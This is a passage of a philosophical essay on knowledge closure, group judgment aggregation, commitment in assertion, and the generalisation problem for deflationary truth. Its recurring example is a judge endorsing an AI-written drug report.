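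Klein's reply has a limit. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver with no evidence about whether a petrol gauge is reliable. The driver believes each reading because the gauge shows it, uses those beliefs to conclude that the gauge was right every time, and infers that it is reliable. Vogel considers this reasoning illegitimate. A judge makes the same mistake by believing twenty statements only because they are in the report and then counting them as twenty successes for the AI system that wrote it.

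### Knowing a conjunction without knowing a conjunct

The example in which a judge knows that the drug lowered blood pressure in trial 41 and nobody forged the records, without knowing that nobody forged them, came from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, gives four conditions for knowing a claim:

1. The claim is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were false, the person would not believe it.
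4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

When the last two conditions hold, the person's belief "tracks" the truth. Closure fails because of condition 3. Nozick says that he knows he is sitting in a chair in Jerusalem. If he weren't, he would be standing up, or in some nearby town, and he wouldn't think he was sitting there. It follows from his sitting in Jerusalem that he is not floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri while scientists feed him the experience of sitting in Jerusalem. But if he were in the tank, he would still believe he wasn't, so he doesn't know that he isn't.

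Nozick thinks that on any theory that requires beliefs to vary with the facts, a person can know a claim without knowing everything it implies. When one claim implies another, the weaker claim may be false only in circumstances much stranger than those in which the stronger one would be false. We have no reason to expect people's beliefs to be equally accurate in both.

Conjunctions are an especially awkward case for Nozick's theory. He pointed out what it implies about them, but many philosophers consider this implication a reason to reject the theory, as Wolff (1998) notes in *Philosophical Explanations*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick also denied that a person who knows a generalisation must know the instances they infer from it. Suppose a judge believes that no journal has retracted any of the 99 trials, based on a database that lists retractions from every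 journal except the one that published trial 41, which hardly ever retracts anything. If the generalisation were false, some other journal would have retracted a trial, and the judge would have seen it. But if the missing journal had retracted trial 41, the judge would have noticed nothing. On Nozick's theory, then, the judge knows that no journal has retracted any of the trials but doesn't know that no journal has retracted trial 41.

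Saul Kripke tried to show that such results arise even without outlandish possibilities. In his example, a driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché barns, all of them blue, and sees a real barn that is red. If there were no red barn there, the driver wouldn't believe there was one. But if there were no barn there at all, the driver might mistake a blue fake for one. So on Nozick's conditions, the driver knows that there is a red barn but doesn't know that there is a barn. In a more careful version of the theory, Nozick asks what the person would believe by the same method. The driver believed there was a barn because of how a red barn looks, and no blue fake looks like that, so the driver knows both things. This resolves the barn case but not the case of the forged records, because a good forgery would have fooled the judge by the same method.

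Fred Dretske also rejects closure. In his example, a zoo visitor sees a zebra and knows that it is one, but doesn't know that it isn't a mule cleverly painted to look like a zebra. John Hawthorne, in his response to Dretske's *The Case against Closure*, argued that anyone who gives up closure must also give up distribution. Roughly, "it is a zebra" implies "it is not a painted mule", so it is equivalent to "it is a zebra and not a painted mule". If knowing a claim puts someone in a position to know its equivalents, the visitor can know this conjunction. By distribution, the visitor can then know that the animal is not a painted mule, which Dretske denies. Hawthorne also appeals to the plausible idea that people should assert only what they know. If distribution fails, a judge could then assert "the drug worked in trial 41 and nobody forged the records", but not "nobody forged the records".

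*Sensitivity and Closure* (2014) replies that Nozick and Dretske have independent reasons to reject Hawthorne's principle about equivalent claims, so his argument doesn't force them to give up distribution. This reply helps Nozick little because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he kept closure for equivalent claims and gave up distribution.

Defenders of closure answer that a similar condition explains the same examples without giving up closure. Dretske requires that the person wouldn't have had their evidence if the claim were false. Steven Luper and Ernest Sosa instead require that the claim would be true if the person had that evidence. Their condition preserves closure because if the claim would be true whenever the judge had this evidence, so would everything it implies. On their account, a judge who works where forgery is a remote possibility knows both that the drug worked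 and that the records are genuine. Where forgery is a live possibility, the judge may know neither.

This account seems better to me only in that it gives up less. Whether it classifies every case correctly is still in dispute.

Nozick's argument would affect only what the judge knows. A judge who claims to know the conjunction and then learns that someone forged the records still has to withdraw that claim.

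### Leitgeb's way of keeping agglomeration

In work published from 2013 onwards, Hannes Leitgeb defends agglomeration as well as distribution. The paradoxes arise from three assumptions: that rational beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction, that degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, and that people should believe exactly those claims whose probability reaches a threshold. Leitgeb keeps all three, but lets the threshold depend on the person's probabilities and on how finely the person divides the possibilities.

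In the simplest version of his theory, a person's strongest belief must be stable, meaning that it would remain more likely than not no matter what compatible information the person learned. The person believes exactly what follows from that belief. Since all the person's beliefs follow from that one claim, their conjunction does too.

Suppose the judge treats each of the 99 trials, one of which was retracted, as a separate possibility. The claim "Trial 41 is not the retracted one" is then very probable but not stable, because its probability would drop to one half if the judge learned that the retracted trial was either 41 or 42. The judge therefore may not believe of any trial that it is in good standing, so the lottery paradox does not arise. If the judge asks only whether trial 41 is the retracted one, without distinguishing among the others, the claim is stable and the judge may believe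 it.

The cost is that what a judge may believe depends on the question. For twenty independent statements at 95 per cent each, the theory gives these results:

| The judge's question | The strongest claim the judge may believe |
|---|---|
| Is statement 17 right? | Statement 17 is right |
| How many statements are wrong? | At most one |
| Which statements are wrong? | At least one statement is right |

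In the last result, where the judge distinguishes every combination of errors, the strongest stable claim is only that at least one statement is right. "At most one is wrong" is no longer stable, because its probability would fall to about 7 per cent if the judge learned that either statement 17 alone is wrong or at least two statements are. Every other claim stronger than "at least one statement is right" fails in a similar way. A judge who believed statement 17 when considering it alone must stop believing it when asked which of the twenty are wrong, without learning anything new about half-lives. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) also makes belief relative to a question, but keeps a threshold as a separate part of the theory, and argues that the resulting theory compares favourably with Leitgeb's.

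### Panels whose verdicts do not fit together

A panel can run into these problems even if each of its members is consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from legal scholarship in which a court of three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
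|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant goes free if the court votes directly on liability, but is liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each of the three premises in favour of the sacrifice has majority support, but every worker rejects one of them and so opposes the sacrifice.

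Majority voting relates parts to wholes much as a threshold does. Every consistent member who accepts "A and B" also accepts A, so A gets at least as many votes as the conjunction. If most of a panel votes that the whole drug report is correct, most of its members are committed to statement 17. But a different majority may accept each of the twenty statements, and there may be no majority for the whole report.

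List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any group of at least two people who judge at least P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation. They look for a voting rule that always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgements. Completeness means that the group accepts either each claim or its negation. The rule must also meet three conditions:

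- Universal domain: it works for every combination of individual judgements, provided that each person's own judgements are complete, consistent and closed.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which members hold which views.
- Systematicity: the verdict on each claim depends only on the members' views of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No such rule exists. The proof for three judges is short. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters. The panel must accept exactly one of a claim and its negation, so either two supporters are enough and one is not, or the reverse. If two are enough, the panel in the contract case accepts both premises but rejects their conjunction, which has one supporter, so the panel's judgements are not closed.

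Suppose instead that one supporter is enough and two are not. If one judge accepts only P, another accepts only Q, and the third accepts neither, the panel accepts both P and Q. It must then accept "P and Q", which no judge supports. Zero supporters must therefore be enough, which means that three are not. Now suppose all three judges accept P and none accepts Q. The panel accepts "P and Q" with zero supporters and rejects P with three, so in this case distribution fails.

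A panel can avoid inconsistency by relaxing one of the requirements. It can give one member the final say, or hope that discussion brings its members' views into line. It can decide in advance which claims are premises, vote only on those and accept whatever follows, although members may disagree about which claims should be premises. It can also demand a larger majority and leave some questions open. List and Pettit report that, with k claims to vote on, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency. Twenty statements and their conjunction make 21 claims, so each would need more than 20/21 of the votes, which means unanimity on any panel of 21 or fewer. They warn that a group that can act only when its members largely agree may get nothing done.

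The same problem arises with "or". Suppose a panel considers the report's statement that either the laboratory mislabelled the samples in trial 12 (A) or its equipment was faulty (B).

| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The panel accepts "A or B", but neither explanation has a majority. If "no" means only that a judge doesn't accept a claim, the panel is like someone who expects one of two candidates to win without predicting which. If "no" means that the claim is false, the panel has accepted "A or B" while denying both A and B. If someone then shows that the equipment worked, the outcome depends on whether judge 2 switches to A, which gives the panel a majority for A, or gives up "A or B", which removes the panel's majority for that claim.

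## Commitment as something a judge undertakes without believing each part

Juries face a form of the same problem. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), asks whether a verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. If it declares what they accept, a juror can endorse a guilty verdict while privately doubting some of the evidence. Some philosophers understand assertion in general in much the same way. On their view, a judge who signs the drug report is committed to all twenty facts in it, even those the judge doubts or has no grounds for, though doubt may have been a good reason not to sign.

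### Accepting a report without believing it

According to Cohen, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true when the subject comes up. To accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context. A pharmacist can decide to work on the basis that a drug is safe, but can't simply decide to believe it. Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, gives the example of a defence lawyer who accepts in her legal work that her client is innocent, but not when deciding whether to take the case. Acceptance doesn't require much confidence. For example, researchers sometimes present papers whose main claims they admit to doubting.

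Cohen holds that someone who accepts a set of premises also accepts any conclusion they see follows from them, but that belief does not work this way. Someone may feel that each of twenty statements is true without feeling that all twenty are. A policy of relying on premises would be of little use to someone who couldn't also rely on what those premises imply. Suppose statement 14 of the report is that the drug does not interact with warfarin, a common blood thinner. A judge who accepts the report for the purpose of prescribing, and knows that it contains statement 14, has a policy of relying on that statement when prescribing for patients on warfarin, even if the judge still feels uneasy about those patients.

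Cohen applies this to acceptance in every context, and he also thinks that nobody can knowingly accept inconsistent claims. As Dellsén points out, he must then say that an author who accepts every statement in a book cannot rationally assert in the preface that one of them is wrong. David Christensen has shown that the same view about belief can have odd consequences. On that view, an author should be prepared to believe that her book has no errors, and therefore that she is amazingly lucky. If she thinks that error-free books win a large prize, and that she would spend it on a sports car, she should expect to be driving one soon. Acceptance leads to similar trouble if nothing limits its context. A hospital that accepted the drug report for every purpose would have no reason to let doctors report mistakes in it.

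Dellsén therefore requires consistency and closure only of the claims that a person accepts in order to understand a particular subject. This seems to leave a historian free to believe that her book on emigration contains a mistake, since that belief explains nothing about emigration. Similarly, a judge who signs a report could accept it for the purpose of prescribing, but not for deciding whether to keep checking it.

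Within those limits, Dellsén has a good argument that being committed to a set of claims also commits a person to their consequences. Suppose a critic shows an author that several claims in her book together imply something controversial. She can accept the conclusion or give up one of the claims, but it would be outrageous to reply that the conclusion has nothing to do with her. A threshold view of belief explains only part of this. If she is permitted to believe whatever is at least 90 per cent likely, and three independent premises each meet that threshold, the negation of the conclusion can be at most 27 per cent likely, so she is not permitted to believe the negation. With 22 premises, however, the negation could be just over 90 per cent likely. The threshold view also fails to explain why her readers would hold her to the conclusion even when it is too unlikely for her to believe, as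 it may be when each premise meets the threshold.

### Keeping score of what a judge has taken on

Cohen explains acceptance by the judge's own policy, whereas Robert Brandom, in work published from the 1990s onwards, explains commitment by how other people treat the judge. In his account, people in a conversation keep score of which claims each speaker is committed to, and so must defend against a proper challenge. They also track which claims the speaker is entitled to, because the speaker has adequate reasons or authority for them.

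When the judge signs the drug report, a pharmacist who is keeping score adds its statements, and whatever follows from them, to the judge's commitments. The pharmacist also treats the judge as entitled to the statements by default, and may repeat them to others and refer any questions back to the judge. The judge must give reasons for them only if someone asks. Neither private doubts nor skipping a page changes the score, so statement 14 is among the judge's commitments even if the judge never read it.

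Suppose the pharmacist now says that two patients on warfarin bled badly after taking the drug, and asks the judge to defend statement 14. The last three rows of this table show ways the judge could respond.

| What happens | Is the judge committed to statement 14? | Is the judge entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge signs the report | Yes | Yes, by default |
| The pharmacist describes the two patients | Yes | Not until the judge answers |
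| The judge cites a sound study of the interaction | Yes | Yes |
| The judge has no answer but keeps the signature in place | Yes | No |
| The judge withdraws the signature | No | No |

A judge who cannot answer a challenge to a claim but leaves the signature in place is committed to the claim without being entitled to it. This usefully describes the problem with signing a report one has barely read. The judge may have said nothing false, but has committed to more than he or she can defend.

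Brandom also allows a speaker to answer a challenge by deferring to someone else who made the same claim. A judge who endorsed an AI system's report would most obviously defer to the system. This could be a good answer if the system can produce a study, but it is weaker if the judge can cite only the system's general record. It is weaker still if developers trained the system on verdicts from judges like this one. The pharmacist would then rely on the judge, and the judge on the system, whose answer would partly reflect what earlier judges were willing to accept.

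### When one part turns out to be false

If a new trial shows that the drug does interact with warfarin, the judge must withdraw the endorsement of the whole report, because the report is correct only if statement 14 is true. Withdrawing ends the commitment, but the judge was still committed until that day. A doctor who relied on statement 14 before then can still ask why the judge signed.

Whether the judge remains committed to the other nineteen statements depends on the judge's grounds for them. If the judge looked up four of them, those grounds remain. The judge was committed to the other fifteen only because they were in the report, so withdrawing the endorsement ends those commitments without committing the judge to the opposite claims. The judge may then sign a corrected report, but that is a new endorsement and needs its own grounds.

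Those grounds are now weaker. For the judge who was unsure whether the AI system was careful or careless, four successful checks had raised the chance that each unread statement was right to about 93 per cent. Learning that statement 14 is wrong lowers that chance to about 82 per cent. Correcting that statement may therefore not be enough to entitle the judge to sign again.

A judge can also regain entitlement. If both patients who bled had been taking high doses of aspirin, which also causes bleeding, their cases would no longer give much reason to doubt statement 14. Schaefer (2016) argues in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning* that Brandom's theory does not allow this, although it happens in most everyday reasoning. In Schaefer's example, someone infers that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, gives up the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, and returns to it on learning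 that Tweety has a jetpack. If Schaefer is right, the theory needs some revision before it can describe a long review in which critics raise objections and later drop them.

Brandom compares commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. Laurier (2009) argues in *Making "Reasons" Explicit* that this cannot be right. The comparison fits judges badly, because people who are obliged to do something are normally also permitted to do it, whereas a judge can be committed to statement 14 without being entitled to it. Laurier also doubts that commitment is normative at all. This may matter less for judges than for a general theory of meaning, because the rules of the review can require a judge to answer challenges even if assertion itself does not.

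### Harman's argument against inferring everything

Gilbert Harman argued that logic alone does not determine what people should infer. "A and B" implies A whether or not anyone is thinking about it, whereas a person infers by adding some beliefs and perhaps dropping others. Most implications are also not worth drawing. If the half-life is 12 hours, it follows that the half-life is 12 hours or the Moon is made of cheese. A judge who tried to believe every such consequence would clutter his or her mind and never finish the review.

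Steinberger (2017), in *Consequence and normative guidance*, follows Harman in treating devising a logic and devising a theory of reasoning as separate tasks. Anyone who thinks logic has authority over reasoning must therefore supply a principle that connects the two.

Harman's argument succeeds against the claim that a judge who signs a report ought to form a belief about each statement. It is less effective against commitment in Brandom's sense, which requires no inference until somebody asks. Brandom himself uses the argument in a lecture, *Logic and the Structure of Reasons* (2025), to separate relations of implication and incompatibility from the practice of inferring.

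### Three strengths of commitment

John MacFarlane gave the name "bridge principles" to the principles that would close Harman's gap. Each has the form "if these premises imply this conclusion, then ...", and ends with a norm for people who believe the premises. The blog post *John MacFarlane, on the Normativity of Logic for Thought* (2026) gives two versions that impose a strict obligation. On one, such people ought to believe the conclusion, and on the other they ought not to disbelieve it. A weaker version gives them only a reason to believe it. For a judge who has endorsed an answer, the corresponding principles are:

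- The judge must accept each part.
- The judge must not reject any part, where rejecting a part means calling it false.
- The judge has reason to accept each part.

Here "must" means that the judge has to either accept statement 14 or withdraw the endorsement of the composite answer. It cannot mean that the judge has to accept the statement whatever happens, because a new trial might refute it.

In the preface case, the judge has accepted twenty statements separately, and together they imply that all twenty are right. A useful comparison is a judge who has signed the report as a whole.

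| Principle | Twenty separate acceptances, with a mistake expected | One signature on the whole report |
|---|---|---|
| Must accept | The judge must accept that all twenty are right or give up one of them | The judge must accept statement 14 or withdraw the signature |
| Must not reject | The judge may take no view on whether all twenty are right, but may not say that one is wrong | The judge may take no view on statement 14, but may not call it false while the signature stands |
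| Has reason to accept | The judge has a reason to think all twenty are right, which a record of past mistakes can outweigh | The judge has a reason to accept statement 14, which other evidence can outweigh even while the signature stands |

The strictest principle is too demanding in the preface case. A judge who has made mistakes in every previous review would have to claim that this one is perfect, or abandon a statement without evidence against it. A judge could follow "must not reject" by saying nothing about the whole set. But Makinson's author says outright that the book contains a mistake, which breaks this rule too. Only "has reason to accept" permits what the author does.

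Only the strictest principle gives the right result for the signed report. "Must not reject" would let the judge call the report correct while taking no view on whether the drug interacts with warfarin. "Has reason to accept" would let the judge call the report correct but statement 14 false, on the ground that other reasons outweighed the reason to accept it. Judges therefore seem to need the strictest principle for what follows from a single endorsement, and a weaker one for what follows only from several endorsements together.

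Hartry Field has proposed a single principle for both cases, that a person's doubt about a conclusion must be no greater than the sum of their doubts about the premises. For twenty statements held at 99 per cent each, this gives the same lower limit as before, 80 per cent confidence in the whole set. At 95 per cent each, it gives no lower limit. When the whole report is the only premise, the judge must be at least as sure of statement 14 as of the report. This explains why the two cases differ, but it is a rule about confidence, and a judge can be committed to a statement without being confident of it.

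A judge's commitment to the parts also depends on how strong the demand to accept the whole was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normative Status of Logic* considers mixed principles, such as the principle that someone who ought to believe the premises has reason to believe the conclusion. It finds such a principle plausible only if the demand about the conclusion is no stronger than the demand about the premises. So a judge who has only some reason to accept a report, perhaps because the AI system usually does well, is not thereby obliged to accept statement 14.

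The preface case also causes difficulty for Brandom. In his account, commitment to one claim rules out entitlement to any claim incompatible with it. If this rule also covers groups of claims, an author who admits in the preface that the book contains a mistake, and who is committed to nineteen of its twenty statements, cannot be entitled to the twentieth. The same reasoning applies to each statement, so the author would lose entitlement to all of them by admitting the mistake. Limiting the rule to pairs of claims avoids this result, but then the rule would no longer apply to someone who makes three claims that cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

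### Fleisher's account of endorsing a theory

Will Fleisher uses "endorsement" for the attitude of researchers who champion a theory they may not believe, which is different from a judge's act of accepting an answer. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators, and she considers this more likely than her own hypothesis, that the moths are signalling to each other. She pursues her hypothesis anyway because few others are working on it.

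Fleisher lists seven marks of endorsement. Researchers who endorse a claim are disposed to assert it, feel obliged to defend it, use it as a premise and plan their research around it. They also stick to it under pressure, do not know it to be false, and aim to promote healthy inquiry by endorsing it. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher gives the example of the biologist Greger Larson, who has argued in print that people domesticated dogs twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said that a bold answer would be 7 out of 10.

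Consistency matters less for Fleisher than for Cohen, because Fleisher lets a researcher endorse conflicting claims in different fields. Within a field, Fleisher uses decision theory and holds that researchers should endorse whatever has the highest expected value on a scale that reflects the aims of inquiry. On this scale, endorsing a contradiction is never better than endorsing something else. Endorsing a consistent conjunction, "A and B", is always at least as good as endorsing A alone, because the conjunction is more informative.

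Fleisher does not state a rule that someone who endorses "A and B" must also endorse A, or that someone who endorses A and B separately must endorse them together. In practice, a researcher who uses "A and B" as a premise will infer A in one step. Other people also exert some pressure. Fleisher observes that a participant who disagrees with a colleague's assertion but lets it stand ends up with inconsistent commitments, and so has to object or change their mind.

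The rule about conjunctions would be a bad one for a judge to follow. Suppose the AI system adds an unsupported twenty-first statement to the drug report. Under the rule, if the new statement is consistent with the others, endorsing the longer report would be worth at least as much as endorsing the shorter one, even if the new statement is false. Fleisher's scale also gives a theory extra value once a researcher has endorsed it, so the endorsement can survive strong evidence against the theory. A judge who learns that statement 14 is false should not keep endorsing the report just because they endorsed it before.

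Fleisher does not intend the account for this kind of work. It allows researchers to assert a controversial theory on modest grounds, but requires much better grounds for reporting the result of a DNA test, because colleagues will rely on it as evidence. Most of the claims in the drug report are like the DNA result. *A Defense of Endorsement* says that people do better to follow their beliefs and degrees of confidence when they bet, build things or advise on public policy. *How to Endorse Conciliationism* adds that nobody should base practical action on a theory they merely endorse. The attitude may suit someone arguing one side of a debate, but not a judge whose verdict decides what happens to patients.

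### Commitments that nobody can discharge

The duty to give reasons is easy to understand when somebody could give them. For statement 14, the judge could search for a study or ask a specialist. But an answer may contain a claim that neither the judge, nor any specialist, nor the AI system can check, such as a claim about how a program behaves on every possible input. If a colleague reasonably doubts such a claim, the judge has no way to answer the doubt.

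If a judge must withdraw their endorsement whenever they can't answer a challenge to a sub-claim, one reasonable doubt about a sub-claim they can't defend is enough to defeat the whole answer. If they don't always have to withdraw, they can keep endorsing the answer indefinitely, and their commitment amounts to a promise to withdraw if somebody finds a counterexample. That promise places very little burden on the judge when nobody can search for one.

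Cohen's account avoids part of the problem, because people can use a claim as a premise without being able to check it. But a policy of relying on a claim doesn't explain the judge's obligations to others who rely on it too. Isaac Levi distinguished between having a commitment and fulfilling it, and held that people should fulfil their commitments as far as they can and try to become better at doing so. This is sensible advice for a judge who needs more time or better tools, but it leaves open what the commitment requires of a judge who couldn't fulfil it even with unlimited time and the best tools.

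## Endorsing generalisations that cannot be checked case by case

Suppose the AI system attaches to the drug report a small program that calculates a dose from a patient's weight in grams. The report states that the dose never exceeds the safe maximum, whatever whole number someone enters. The judge could test a million inputs but could never test them all, because there are infinitely many whole numbers.

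A judge who endorses a statement about every whole number is still committed to each case of it. If the dose is safe for every whole number, it is safe for 70,000. But the judge cannot verify the statement by checking every case, as they could check 99 clinical trials for retractions, because there are infinitely many whole numbers.

The disquotational account of truth has the same difficulty. Its equivalence schema has infinitely many instances, and critics argue that general claims about truth don't follow from them.

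### Why the instances do not add up

The claim that every sentence of the form "if p, then p" is true implies, with the schema, that if it is raining, then it is raining, that if snow is white, then snow is white, and so on. The logician Alfred Tarski, whose work in the 1930s made the schema famous, saw that the reverse step, from the instances to the general claim, fails. Logicians call a theory omega-incomplete if it proves of each thing individually that it has some property, but doesn't prove that everything has it.

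In a well-known example from arithmetic, logicians represent every proof by a number. If arithmetic is consistent, you can choose any number and show by calculation that it does not represent a proof of "0 = 1". But Kurt Gödel showed that, if arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the general statement that no number represents such a proof.

For the schema, the argument relies on compactness, the property of ordinary logic that whatever follows from infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them.

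1. Suppose someone has proved, from instances of the schema, that every sentence of the form "if p, then p" is true.
2. A proof has finitely many lines, so this one uses finitely many instances. Say that they concern a hundred sentences.
3. Write those hundred sentences on a list, and call a sentence "list-true" if it is on the list and is also true.
4. Now replace "true" with "list-true" throughout the proof. All hundred instances remain correct. If "snow is white" is on the list, for example, then it is list-true if and only if snow is white.
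5. The conclusion becomes false, because infinitely many sentences of the form "if p, then p" are not on the list.
6. A valid proof stays valid when one predicate replaces another throughout, and it never leads from correct premises to a false conclusion. So the supposed proof was not valid.

Using more instances only makes the list longer.

### The general rule of distribution

The same argument applies to distribution, the general rule that whenever a conjunction is true, both of its conjuncts are true. For any particular report of the form "A and B", the schema and the logic of "and" are enough to show that if the report is true, so is A. But suppose the list includes "A and B" and omits A. If A and B both hold, the conjunction is list-true but A is not. The general rule is therefore false of list-truth even though every listed instance of the schema is correct, so the schema alone is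 not enough to prove the rule.

This matters little to a judge assessing a particular report, who can always go through its derivation. It matters more to someone reasoning about reports that don't exist yet, such as a developer deciding what a judge's approval will mean across a training run.

Logicians usually fill the gap with compositional axioms, which explain the truth of a complex sentence by the truth of simpler ones. For arithmetical sentences that don't themselves contain "true", they are roughly as follows:

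- For every number n, the sentence "n is even" is true if and only if n is even, and likewise for the other basic predicates.
- The negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true.
- A conjunction is true if and only if both of its conjuncts are true.
- A sentence of the form "every number is F" is true if and only if, for each number n, the sentence "n is F" is true.

The last three are single statements about all sentences of a certain kind, whereas the schema only gives a separate statement for each sentence. The axiom for conjunction implies both distribution and agglomeration for truth. Together with the axiom for negation, it also implies the claim about "if p, then p". In classical logic, "if p, then p" is equivalent to "not both p and not-p", which, by the two axioms, could fail to be true only if p were both true and not true.

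### The generalisation problem

Since the 1980s, many deflationists have simply adopted these axioms. But anyone who claims that the instances of the schema are a complete account of truth needs to explain where the axioms come from. Anil Gupta argued that people who understand "true" and "if" can know, without further evidence, that every sentence of the form "if p, then p" is true. An account of what "true" means should therefore explain how they know it. Philosophers call this challenge the generalisation problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it somewhat ironic, because deflationists say that the whole purpose of the word "true" is to express generalisations.

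Vann McGee showed that for any claim, one can construct a self-referring sentence whose instance of the schema is equivalent to that claim. Every generalisation about truth therefore follows from some instance, but so does "Santa Claus exists", as Zhang and Horsten (2023) point out in *The Minimalist Theory of Truth and the Generalisation Problem*. A deflationist has to exclude such instances, and so cannot use them to derive the generalisations.

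Horwich first answered by adding a rule of inference that lets one conclude that every proposition has a property from the premises that this proposition has it, that the next one has it, and so on for all of them. This is a version of the omega-rule. Panu Raatikainen objected that human beings cannot reason from infinitely many premises. Adding the rule to basic arithmetic also yields every true sentence of arithmetic, which is impossible for any theory whose proofs a person or a computer could check. In the case of the dosing program, the judge could use the rule only after establishing the result for every input, which the judge can't do.

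Horwich's later proposal is more realistic. In 2001 he wrote that someone who can establish, for any F, that it is G, and who recognises this ability, will conclude that every F is G. The judge doesn't have to go through the cases, but must realise that he or she could establish any of them. A later version required only a disposition to accept each case for "uniform reasons". Bradley Armour-Garb replied that people who haven't noticed this disposition in themselves won't accept the generalisation. He also thought that moving from "for each F, she would accept that it is G" to "she would accept that every F is G" assumes what Horwich needs to show. Another difficulty is that the proposal, as worded, predicts what people will conclude, whereas solving the problem requires a rule about what they may reasonably conclude.

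Zhang and Horsten turn the 2001 version into such a rule by replacing "can establish" with "can prove". Their rule applies to a theory that contains basic arithmetic and the instances of the schema. If one can prove in this theory that, for every F, the theory contains a proof that it is G, then one may conclude that every F is G. For example, for any sentence A, the instances of the schema for A and for not-A together imply that not-A is true if and only if A is not true. Arithmetic is strong enough to prove that this derivation works for every sentence, so the rule gives the general axiom for negation. The axiom for conjunction follows in the same way. The axiom for "every number" takes a second round, in which the rule applies to the stronger theory produced by the first.

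This answers Raatikainen, because the rule has only one premise and someone can prove it. It answers the charge of circularity, because the proofs that the premise mentions belong to the theory without the rule. Zhang and Horsten also argue that the lottery paradox doesn't threaten the rule, because the paradox depends on small doubts about each ticket adding up, and a proof from necessary premises leaves no doubt to add.

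The theory still cannot express Gupta's example "there are as many truths as untruths", since it concerns sets of sentences. I think a more serious objection is that the rule is not an instance of the schema either. Zhang and Horsten say that the rule belongs to mathematics, so the schema can still be the whole theory of truth. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a person who accepts the schema should accept the rule.

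Other deflationists try to avoid the problem by replacing the schema with one general definition: a proposition is true if and only if, for some p, it is the proposition that p, and p. This uses higher-order quantification, in which p stands in for whole sentences, as it does in Ramsey's "for every p, if he asserts p, then p". Generalisations follow from the definition because it is already general. Critics usually object that "for some p" needs explaining. If it means that some sentence put in place of p gives a true result, the definition is circular. Critics add that the definition might not pick out the right propositions. For instance, if only existing sentences can replace p, a true proposition that no sentence expresses would not count as true.

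Hartry Field proposed rules for reasoning with the schema itself, leaving p unfilled. *A Deductive Solution to the Generalisation Problem for Horwich’s Minimalism about Truth* (2023) similarly argues that a single example is enough if one treats it as arbitrary, as geometers do when they prove a theorem about all triangles by drawing one. The proof for "if snow is white, then snow is white" doesn't depend on anything about snow, but one of its premises is the instance of the schema for that particular sentence. A critic will ask what entitles us to treat the sentence as arbitrary when the proof uses a premise about it.

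### Trusting a theory that one accepts

Philosophers of mathematics have asked an earlier version of the question of why anyone should accept Zhang and Horsten's rule. A person who accepts a theory presumably also thinks that whatever it proves is correct. Logicians express this extra thought with reflection principles, which vary in strength.

Local reflection covers one sentence at a time, as in "if the theory proves that 7 is prime, then 7 is prime". Applied to "0 = 1", it implies that the theory is consistent, because 0 is not 1 and so the theory doesn't prove that it is. Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so even local reflection goes beyond the theory. Uniform reflection is stronger. For each property F that the theory can express, it includes the statement that for every number n, if the theory proves that n is F, then n is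 F. Solomon Feferman showed that uniform reflection is equivalent to a rule of inference, and Zhang and Horsten's rule is the same one applied to the schema.

Walter Dean coined the term "implicit commitment thesis" for the claim that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is also committed to some statements that those axioms don't prove. Reflection principles are the main candidates. *Reflecting on believability* (Głowacki and Łełyk, 2024) distinguishes two readings of "committed" in this literature. On the stronger reading, which Dean uses, a person who accepts the theory must accept the further statements, while on the weaker one the person is entitled to accept them.

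For a long time the thesis rested mostly on the feeling that it would be odd to accept a theory and doubt its consistency. In *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories*, Łełyk and Nicolai derive uniform reflection from two principles that look much weaker.

- **Invariance.** Suppose a simple procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof of the same result in a second theory, and elementary arithmetic can verify that it does. Then whoever accepts the second theory also has the commitments of someone who accepts the first.
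- **Axiomatic reflection.** Suppose elementary arithmetic can verify that "n is F" is an axiom of a theory for every number n. Then whoever accepts the theory is committed to "every number is F".

The second principle is about axioms, not theorems. A machine can check whether a sentence is an axiom by inspecting it, whereas a search for a proof may never end.

Now let S be a theory that contains elementary arithmetic, and write "n is safe" for "the dosing program returns a safe dose for input n". The proof then goes roughly like this:

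1. For any possible proof d and any input n, form the conditional "if d is a proof in S that n is safe, then n is safe".
2. S proves every one of these conditionals. If d is such a proof, then S proves that n is safe, and the conditional follows. If d is not such a proof, a calculation in S shows that it isn't, and the conditional follows because its "if" clause is false.
3. Construct a new theory whose axioms are those of elementary arithmetic plus all of the conditionals. Step 2 provides a simple way to turn proofs in the new theory into proofs in S. By invariance, whoever accepts S has the commitments of someone who accepts the new theory.
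4. In the new theory, the conditional is an axiom for every d and n. By axiomatic reflection, whoever accepts that theory is committed to the general statement that for every d and n, if d is a proof in S that n is safe, then n is safe.
5. So whoever accepts S is committed to this: for every n, if S proves that n is safe, then n is safe.

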